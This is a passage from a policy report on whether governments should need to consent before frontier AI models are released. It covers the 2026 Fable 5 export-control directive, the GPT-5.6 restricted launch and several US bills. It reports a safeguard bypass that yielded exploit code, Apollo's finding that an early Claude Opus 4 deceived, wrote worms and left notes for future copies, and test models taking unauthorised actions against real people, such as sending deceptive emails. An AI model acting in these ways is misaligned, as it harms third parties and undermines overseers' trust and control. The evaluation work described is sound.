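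The directive did not apply to American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

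Anthropic later tested several less capable models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all of them could reproduce the exploit demonstration. A senior official instead blamed the controls on Anthropic's response to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, because the government published no standard that Fable 5 had failed.

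Cooperating with government testers did not protect Anthropic. The company says it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations for weeks before the launch. Sexton (2026) adds in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the officials Amazon alerted had taken no part in the earlier evaluations.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the directive, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. In a post quoted by CyberScoop,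 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His wording resembles that of a product licence, although the directive had concerned only access by foreigners.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind. It was an emergency order because it came three days after release and rested on evidence of danger. The department obtained a change in the product without writing that change into law, as a body that can only refuse would. The order worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself and could switch both models off.

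### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

The next intervention came before release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. No American developer had received such a request before a launch. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model, so he also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

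OpenAI began a preview the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), about 20 companies took part with the government's approval. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The difference matters because approval would mean that officials had a say in who could use the model. OpenAI objected to the arrangement becoming the long-term default, but said it had agreed because this seemed the best route to a wide release within weeks.

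The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, then ran more tests. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to deal with questions as they arose. The administration cleared the wider launch, and OpenAI released the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Four days before the launch, PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reported an assurance from the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, that the administration would not require formal licensing.

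Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. The request to OpenAI became public 13 days after the directive, which fits his argument. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic shut its models down, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain the whole arrangement, though it may explain why OpenAI accepted terms it disliked.

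Under the June order, a developer that hears nothing from the government is free to release its model, but in this episode OpenAI waited for the government's approval.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The June order called for a framework, which the White House presented on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies agreed to it, and the administration decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people familiar with the discussions, whose accounts appear in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

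By these accounts, the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one of Nolan's sources said that both of these terms lacked a clear definition. A developer can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible. Officials from across the administration review it, with no single agency in charge. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees may face limits on using it. Most proposals for controlling releases do not limit use inside the company.

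Models with published weights appear to fall outside the framework. Nobody can undo their release, so a review beforehand would be more valuable for them than for an online service. That would leave out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American scheme would have little influence over their makers. Some smaller American developers fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them.

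Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, led a coalition that wrote to the president on 9 September asking for publication (ARI (2026)). Critics of regulation were unhappy too, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement "de facto licensing". The libertarian Cato Institute opposes an FDA for AI but thinks this process may be worse than a formal one. A drug regulator must decide on technical grounds and publish its reasons, and companies can appeal its decisions.

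Cato also predicts that companies which refuse the voluntary tests will face retaliation. The Fable 5 case is poor evidence for this, because Anthropic had submitted to testing and the government acted anyway. It better supports Cato's other complaint, that nobody outside the government knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

The last step came on 29 September, when Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

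Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised. Internal controls would monitor models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team would check that those controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator would then make its own assessment. A committee of independent directors would receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

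The auditor checks whether the controls operate as intended, not whether a particular model should be released. If the auditor finds the controls inadequate, nothing in the accord prevents a launch. The directors might stop one, but they could have done so before the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves". Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain who would sit on it or what it could do.

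### A power to block without a consent requirement

The table sets the five American steps against the main elements of binding consent.

| Step in 2026 | Did it hold back a model? | Legal basis | Who decided | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | No | Presidential order, voluntary for developers | NSA director, on which models are covered | None; the benchmarks are classified |
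| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Yes, after release | Export-control powers | Commerce Department | None |
| Request about GPT-5.6, June | Yes, for 13 days | A request | White House offices and the Commerce Department | None |
| Framework, August | Unknown | Voluntary agreement | Officials from several agencies | None; the text is secret |
| Accord, 29 September | No | None | Each company | One page of general commitments |

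Only the June directive and the request to OpenAI held back a model, and neither enforced a general duty to obtain consent. The directive restricted exports of two named products, and OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request, whatever the commercial risk. The president controls every body in the table except the companies. A refusal by any of these offices is therefore a decision by the same administration that promotes the industry, and no other body checks it.

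Without criteria, a developer cannot test its model for compliance, and officials may treat similar products differently. Sexton asks whether they would have responded in the same way to a similar report about GPT-5.5. The Department of Defense had been in a dispute with Anthropic over its contract since February and had designated the company a supply chain risk, so some observers suspect that the directive was a further punishment. The Commerce Department published no reasoning for the ban or its withdrawal, so observers cannot prove this and the department cannot easily disprove it.

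The public's protection is just as uncertain. Officials learned of the Fable 5 technique because Amazon told them. A consent law would have required someone to examine the safeguards before 9 June and record a decision. But a consenting body with the same knowledge as Anthropic's outside testers might well have approved the release, since those testers had found no method that broadly defeated the safeguards.

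### What happens to evaluators' advice

Nearly all outside evaluation of AI models is advisory. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, looking for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million, which he considers too little for systematic testing, and notes that developers can withdraw at any time. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, and developers also give private organisations access to their models. The developer then decides what to change, whether to release the model and usually how much of the advice to publish.

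The clearest recorded case of advice against a release concerns Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic launched in May 2025. Before the launch, Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive their users and developers, tested an early version in scenarios where deception would help it pursue a goal. Apollo found that this version deceived more than any frontier model it had studied. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, either inside the company or outside it.

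Anthropic recorded the advice in the model's system card, the report it publishes with each major release. It had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and attributed the problem mainly to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions from whoever set the model up. It believed further training had largely removed this cause, and released a later version. It had not commissioned a comparable evaluation of that final version, but was confident that the model behaved similarly to other recent models.

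The version Apollo objected to never went on sale, so Anthropic did not ignore the objection. Apollo's advice can't be credited for this, however, because Anthropic had found the problem itself. A consent requirement would have added a second review after the retraining. The EU's Council must consult the Parliament again if it substantially rewrites a proposal, but a developer that retrains a model after an unfavourable opinion has no duty to seek another, so outsiders have to trust its report that the problem is fixed.

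The published record is probably incomplete as well. Anthropic chose to print an unfavourable opinion. If another developer received one and left it out of its documentation, outsiders could not count it, so nobody can calculate an agreement rate for AI like the one researchers have calculated for the FDA's committees.

The August framework would narrow the gap between the tested version and the released one, because it covers models that are nearly ready to launch. But a developer that learns of a serious fault in the last 30 days before launch has little time to retrain and stands to lose a good deal of money if it delays. An evaluator that sees several versions over a longer period could find faults early and still check the final version.

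Government evaluators have more influence when officials with real power act on their results, as when GPT-5.6 was cleared after CAISI's tests. But even inside government, their views are only advice. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It is unclear from Anthropic's post whether the Commerce Department had banned the model without the support of CAISI, its own testing unit, or whether CAISI formed its opinion of the old safeguards only after the ban.

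Testing can itself cause harm. In July, Britain's institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities on the software site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real projects. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. It is now building stricter network controls and live monitoring, which a body required to examine models before release would need from the start.

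Mondaq reports that Illinois's S.B. 315 is the first state measure to require yearly independent audits of frontier models. Because the audits are annual rather than tied to each release, a developer could launch a new model the week after an audit ended.

### The gates in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does require binding consent before police use live facial recognition or similar systems in public places. Article 5 allows such use only to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in serious cases. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance, and may do so only if it finds, on objective evidence, that the use is necessary and proportionate.

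In an urgent case the police may start using the system before they have authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The exceptions also apply only in member states that have passed a law allowing them. The authorisation requirement is close to the British double lock on surveillance warrants, and it would satisfy the test of independence that the EU's judges applied to Estonian prosecutors. But it controls how police use a system, and Article 5 does not require a company to get anyone's authorisation to develop one.

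For products, the Act relies mainly on certification, which companies can often do themselves. Companies that sell systems for hiring, credit scoring or school admissions check their own compliance. Those that sell systems for remote identification, for sorting people by sensitive characteristics or for recognising emotions may also do so if they have fully applied the EU's harmonised technical standards. If those standards do not exist or the company has not fully followed them, a notified body must assess the system and can refuse a certificate. The company chooses that body, as makers of medical devices do, but must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public supervisory authority does the assessment instead.

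The Act also requires a company to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the company did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes the company described in advance do not count. A similar rule might suit AI models reasonably well, though developers would have an incentive to describe future changes as broadly as the reviewer would accept.

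None of these certification duties is in force yet. An amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses, including biometric systems, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery to 2 August 2028. The ban and the consent requirement in Article 5 have applied since February 2025.

General-purpose models come under separate rules, which have no approval step. An AFP report in Aletihad (2026) contrasts the American order with the EU's binding duties on safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing a threshold of training compute, or of learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties,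 and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. To stop a dangerous model before its launch, European officials would therefore have to rely on an order against that particular developer.

### China's filing before launch

China comes closest to a general requirement for consent. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. For chatbots offered to the public, this has worked as prior approval. The company submits its assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The office runs its own tests and passes the file to the national administration, which decides whether to accept it. By the end of 2024 the administration had accepted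 302 services.

Unlike the American process, the Chinese one has public pass marks. Under a technical document from 2024, companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A developer can therefore check before applying whether its model is likely to pass.

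The first group of risks the tests cover is content that violates "core socialist values", including threats to state power. The other groups are discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of individual rights and unreliable answers. Little of this bears on whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control, so a model could pass every test and still be dangerous in the ways that worried officials in Washington.

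The Cyberspace Administration is a state and Communist Party body that answers to the leadership whose authority the content rules protect. No other institution has to agree to its decisions, and none can protect a developer or the public from its mistakes. In consent law terms, its approval is a licence from a single authority. The requirement applies to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts research and internal use, so a company could use a powerful model among its own staff without a licence.

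Most other governments have less than this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2026) used public information to assess how prepared 24 countries were at the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reducing risks, limiting what AI systems are permitted to do and controlling deployment. That category is much wider than prior consent, so the share of countries where an independent body could stop a release must be smaller still.

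## Which proposals would require consent before an AI release?

Hardly any American proposal would require an outside body's consent before an AI release. The 2026 bills would mostly give outsiders access to a model, a chance to criticise it, or the power to order it off the market. A 2024 Senate bill that never became law and a researcher's proposal come closest to binding consent.

| Proposal | What the outside body would get | Who could stop a release |
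|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill, July 2026 | Access 21 days before release, and a chance to advise | Nobody, once the developer has given access |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | Access and testing, as a condition of release | The developer, by not taking part |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Regular assessments by licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft, September 2026 | A government power to block, still under negotiation | The government, unless a court disagrees |
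| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Periodic evaluations by registered private evaluators | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Romney's bill, 2024 | A 90-day review with a presumption of approval | Probably the reviewing office |
| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | Binding consent, before training and again before release | The regulator |

### Access without a power to refuse

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed two AI safety bills in 2026. The first, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), came in July and would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Five federal officials would choose members, and the Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including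 some from AI companies.

The board could not refuse a release. Its duties are to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and to write best practices on matters such as documentation and cybersecurity. The bill also makes it follow the procedures of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs committees that advise the government.

At least 21 days before release, a developer would have to give the NSA's AI security centre the model, including the weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA would then share "voluntary security guidance". According to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, the bill does not make release depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and has no process for settling disagreements about the results. A developer could therefore release a model after 21 days even if the NSA thought it was dangerous.

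This is less clear for a developer that fails to give access. It faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance", so the fine seems to run until the NSA issues its guidance. A developer that gave access on time would owe nothing, even if guidance never arrived.

Warner's second bill, in September, would have given an AI Safety Board access to models 45 days before release. More time helps reviewers find problems, but it does not by itself let them stop a release. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The Texas Republican Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Warner promised to keep trying.

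A 2025 bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would go further. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to enter it in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over its code, training data and weights. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would "condition deployment on compliance", with steep daily fines. This would create a hold point, but developers would pass it by taking part in the programme. The tests would provide information to Congress, and the department would have to draft a plan for permanent oversight.

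Many of these proposals require a model to be tested before release but do not require it to pass. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a think tank's commentary on one proposed framework, describes a mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. More staff would get the evaluations finished on time, but a developer could still release a model that had done badly.

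Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published on 7 October, leaves more room for a veto. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that NIST would set safety standards, and independent auditors would verify that developers meet them before releasing covered models. Whether the auditors could block a release, and so how much the framework would change, would depend on the wording of the statute. They could block one if the statute barred release without a favourable audit, but they would only be advisers if it required just that an audit take place.

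### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It was part of a draft that they released in June and then split into 11 bills. They introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

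The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places more duties on larger developers. It addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. To qualify, the incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

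Two of the bill's duties resemble consent requirements but are not. A developer must publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments, but may do so when it releases the model. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current "disclosure statement" on file with the Commerce Department, listing the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. This is registration rather than licensing, because the bill gives officials no power to reject the statement because a model is dangerous.

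The main outside check applies only to "very large" developers, which over the previous three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each must hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier assesses whether the company's safeguards are good enough that the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks. At least every six months, it reports to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.

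If the verifier recommends changes, the company has 14 days to describe what it will do. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough, and the opinion must reach the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. The bill lets regulations specify when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill itself only requires the company to respond to the recommendations. The listed penalties are for failing to hire a verifier, respond to it, give it access or report truthfully, so a company could decline every recommendation and still meet those duties.

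The reports are not tied to releases, so a company could launch several models between two six-monthly reports. If the verifier concludes that new capabilities have invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it must send another report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, but no clause requires a company to delay a release while an assessment is under way.

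The licensing rules give verifiers an unusual reason to be candid. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. Verifiers' other incentives to be candid are weaker, since the company chooses which verifier to hire and the bill shields verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

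The system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would not need a verifier until a year after the first one with spare capacity was licensed. If the rules took the full 180 days, the requirement would take effect about 18 months after the bill became law, which is longer than many frontier models stay at the frontier.

### From a verifier's warning to an emergency order

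A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. "Imminent" means present or impending, so the Secretary could act before a launch.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order and then a final one. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the danger is too urgent, the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lapses after 45 days at the latest. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold one and decide. If both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one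 lapses. A final order requires written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings.

This power is strong once used. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer cannot ordinarily challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaces it, and a judge may set aside the final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary or an officer the Secretary appoints decides whether the evidence is adequate.

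Nobody can make the Secretary use the power, though. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can order a suspension without the Under Secretary's agreement. The bill doesn't stop the Secretary from ignoring a verifier's referral, or require the Secretary to explain a decision to do nothing. The president can fire the Secretary, so a model that a verifier thought dangerous would stay on sale if the administration wanted it to.

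The gap is widest for models that fail the verifier's test but do not clearly meet the Secretary's threshold for acting. Suppose a verifier concludes that a model's risks outweigh its benefits but expects no catastrophe for some months. The verifier reports this and recommends changes, but the company can still release the model. The definition of an imminent risk is loose enough that the Secretary could justify either acting or not acting in many such cases.

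The bill would also make the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government repeated its June directive against Anthropic on that ground, the directive would be unenforceable and Anthropic could sue. Developers would gain a good deal, because the Secretary would have to give reasons, state what would end the order, and publish final orders.

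The bill would bar states from creating their own consent requirements. They could not impose new duties on developers concerning outside verification of catastrophic risk. The bill expressly includes any requirement to obtain "certification" or "other approval" as a condition of release. After *Slaughter*, a state board was the most obvious American body that could have had both a veto over private companies and members the president could not fire. The bill would rule out such a veto without creating a federal one.

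### Asking a judge to block a model

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

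Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the company and its models. The company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to report it to the department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the verifier reaches its conclusion, which could be weeks before it finishes a full assessment.

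The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are high, but the FRONTIER Act has the same ones. The larger difference is who can order a suspension. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, and only the judge could suspend the model. The draft bars every other department, agency and officer from doing so.

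This design requires binding consent to suspend a model, not to release one. The Commerce Department decides whether to suspend, but a judge must agree before the suspension takes effect. If the judge refuses or has not yet ruled, the model stays available. The arrangement is close to the British double lock on surveillance warrants.

This has an advantage in the United States because federal judges have life tenure. A president who disliked a ruling could not replace the judge, but could dismiss the Commerce Secretary or, after *Slaughter*, almost certainly the members of an AI board. However, the judge would hear only the cases the department chose to bring.

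The Republican majority leader, John Thune, has drafted a bill with Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. The government would not need a judge's permission first. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, but the time the case took would probably count against the company.

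The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Warner, who was reviewing the bill at the time, had the impression that it was much weaker. He described much of it in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* as reporting on incidents after they happen, and objected that "We can't wait to have an incident". The two accounts may be compatible, because a bill can contain both reporting rules and a power to block, but a power that officials use only after an incident report is an emergency order rather than a requirement for consent before release.

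The negotiators also disagreed over who would run the safety tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

### The designs closest to consent

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, sponsored it with support from senators of both parties. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* (2024), developers would have had to give the office 90 days to review a model's safeguards against extreme risks, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. Violators could have faced up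 to ten years in prison and fines of up to $1 million a day.

Romney's bill included a "presumption of approval", to avoid needless obstacles to deployment. The phrase implies that the office could have refused a model, which would make this binding consent. But if the office had found worrying but inconclusive evidence after 90 days, the presumption would have required it to approve the model.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), an early research proposal, would extend approval regulation, the system used for drugs and aircraft, to the largest AI projects. A developer would need explicit approval before starting large-scale training and again before deploying the finished model. To get approval, it would have to provide evidence that the model is safe. Monitoring would continue after deployment. The first approval matters because a company that has already spent heavily on training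 will press hard for permission to deploy. A single authority would grant the approvals, as with most licences.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that goes further than the company's draft bill. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. This hold point would give evaluators time to find faults. When it ended, the developer could proceed without any body's consent unless the government used its power to block.

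Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban rather than a consent requirement. Their bill, which PBS News covered on 23 September in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), would ban AI that exceeds human intelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI. Under a ban, unlike a consent requirement, developers could not win approval by showing that a system is safe, and only a new law could allow its release. If the agency also issued permits for less powerful systems, it would be a consenting body for those, though the president could presumably dismiss its head.

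### Who has to prove what

The same test results can lead to opposite outcomes under a system of court-ordered blocks and one that requires consent before release, because the burden of proof falls on different parties.

| | Who has to make the case | What they have to show | The model in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding consent | The developer | That the model meets the safety standard | Unreleased |
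| FRONTIER Act order | The Commerce Secretary | Adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk | Available until the Secretary acts, then suspended |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, before a judge | An imminent risk above the thresholds | Available until the judge rules |

In the worked example of AI releases, the consenting body refused 3 dangerous models and 8.55 safe ones, so a refused model had only about a 26% chance of being dangerous. If the government instead had to persuade a judge, on the usual civil standard, that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, it would lose every case in which the body's adverse finding was its only evidence.

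Some files would contain stronger evidence than others. But if the average is 26%, no more than about half of the refused models could have reached 50%, and the government would lose at least the other half of the cases. The refusals were still worth making for anyone who thought releasing a dangerous model was more than 2.85 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If it were 45 times as bad, releasing all the refused models would do 135 units of harm for a gain of 8.55, where one unit is the harm of blocking one safe model.

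A judge deciding whether a risk is imminent would not need proof that a disaster is likely, which helps the government. But the government would still have to show that the risk is imminent, which is difficult because a model that can help design a biological weapon may be on sale for a year before anyone tries to use it for that. A body whose consent was required could refuse the model because of that capability alone.

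When a model's safety is in doubt, a binding consent requirement keeps it off the market. The developer loses sales while it gathers more evidence, and its customers go without a product that may well have been safe. If the government must instead obtain a court order, the model stays available until the government has proved its case, and the public bears the risk in the meantime.

The burden of proof also affects how developers handle evidence. A developer that needs consent has a strong reason to run convincing tests and share the results, as EDF did when it inspected more of the Hunterston core, while one that can be stopped only on proof of danger has little reason to look hard for it. The Commission faced this problem over the French nuclear tests, when France held most of the evidence. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses it by letting verifiers demand documents and requiring them to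 report any limits the company puts on their work. But if the evidence remains unclear, the release goes ahead.

The case for a court order is strongest where the government is likely to abuse a veto. If officials had needed to prove danger to a judge, they would have had to explain the June directive. Under a consent law, a hostile administration could delay an application until the developer's model was obsolete. The law could protect developers against this with published standards, a deadline and a quick appeal, while still requiring them to prove safety before release.

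### The next Congress

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an Associated Press story from November, lists safety standards, data centres, and more monitoring and research among the Democrats' possible first steps. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants strong requirements for third-party evaluation. Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee, which would give her framework a better chance than it had in October. Cruz hoped that the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

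Most of these proposals concern testing and reporting. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The same story describes President Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder the industry. A bill requiring consent before release would therefore probably need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to become law before January 2029.

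## Would a consent gate work for advanced AI models?

Even if Congress passed a consent requirement, it might be hard to apply to AI models, because they differ from drugs and reactors in ways that matter to a regulator. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the conditions that drug approval depends on and compares them with those for frontier AI. Daniel Carpenter is the political scientist who studied the FDA's review deadlines. The paper defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on. The regulator can insist on good tests because it will refuse approval without them, and the company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator's standard is usually higher than its own.

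A consent gate works for drugs because the product is a specific molecule, and regulators know which firms make it, know most of the ways it can hurt people, and can see the trials. Companies also find it hard to sell an unapproved drug at scale without being noticed. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell judged that frontier AI met these conditions poorly, though they added that this did not prove a gate was impossible. They thought the greatest obstacles were enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

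### Deciding what counts as one model

Unlike a drug molecule, which stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, an AI model can change at any time if a developer or customer trains it further or builds it into software that gives it tools. Either step can make the model more dangerous, so the consenting body would have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one.

Most proposals cover models based on the computing power used to train them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this measure is getting worse. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Although o1-mini almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, it could beat many frontier models at coding. Such models also do better with more time to think, so the same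 model's capability can vary with how much computing a user pays for.

Counting the operations is also difficult. A law would have to settle whether to include the computing that produced artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarted halfway. Companies would have a reason to choose the answers that kept them under the threshold.

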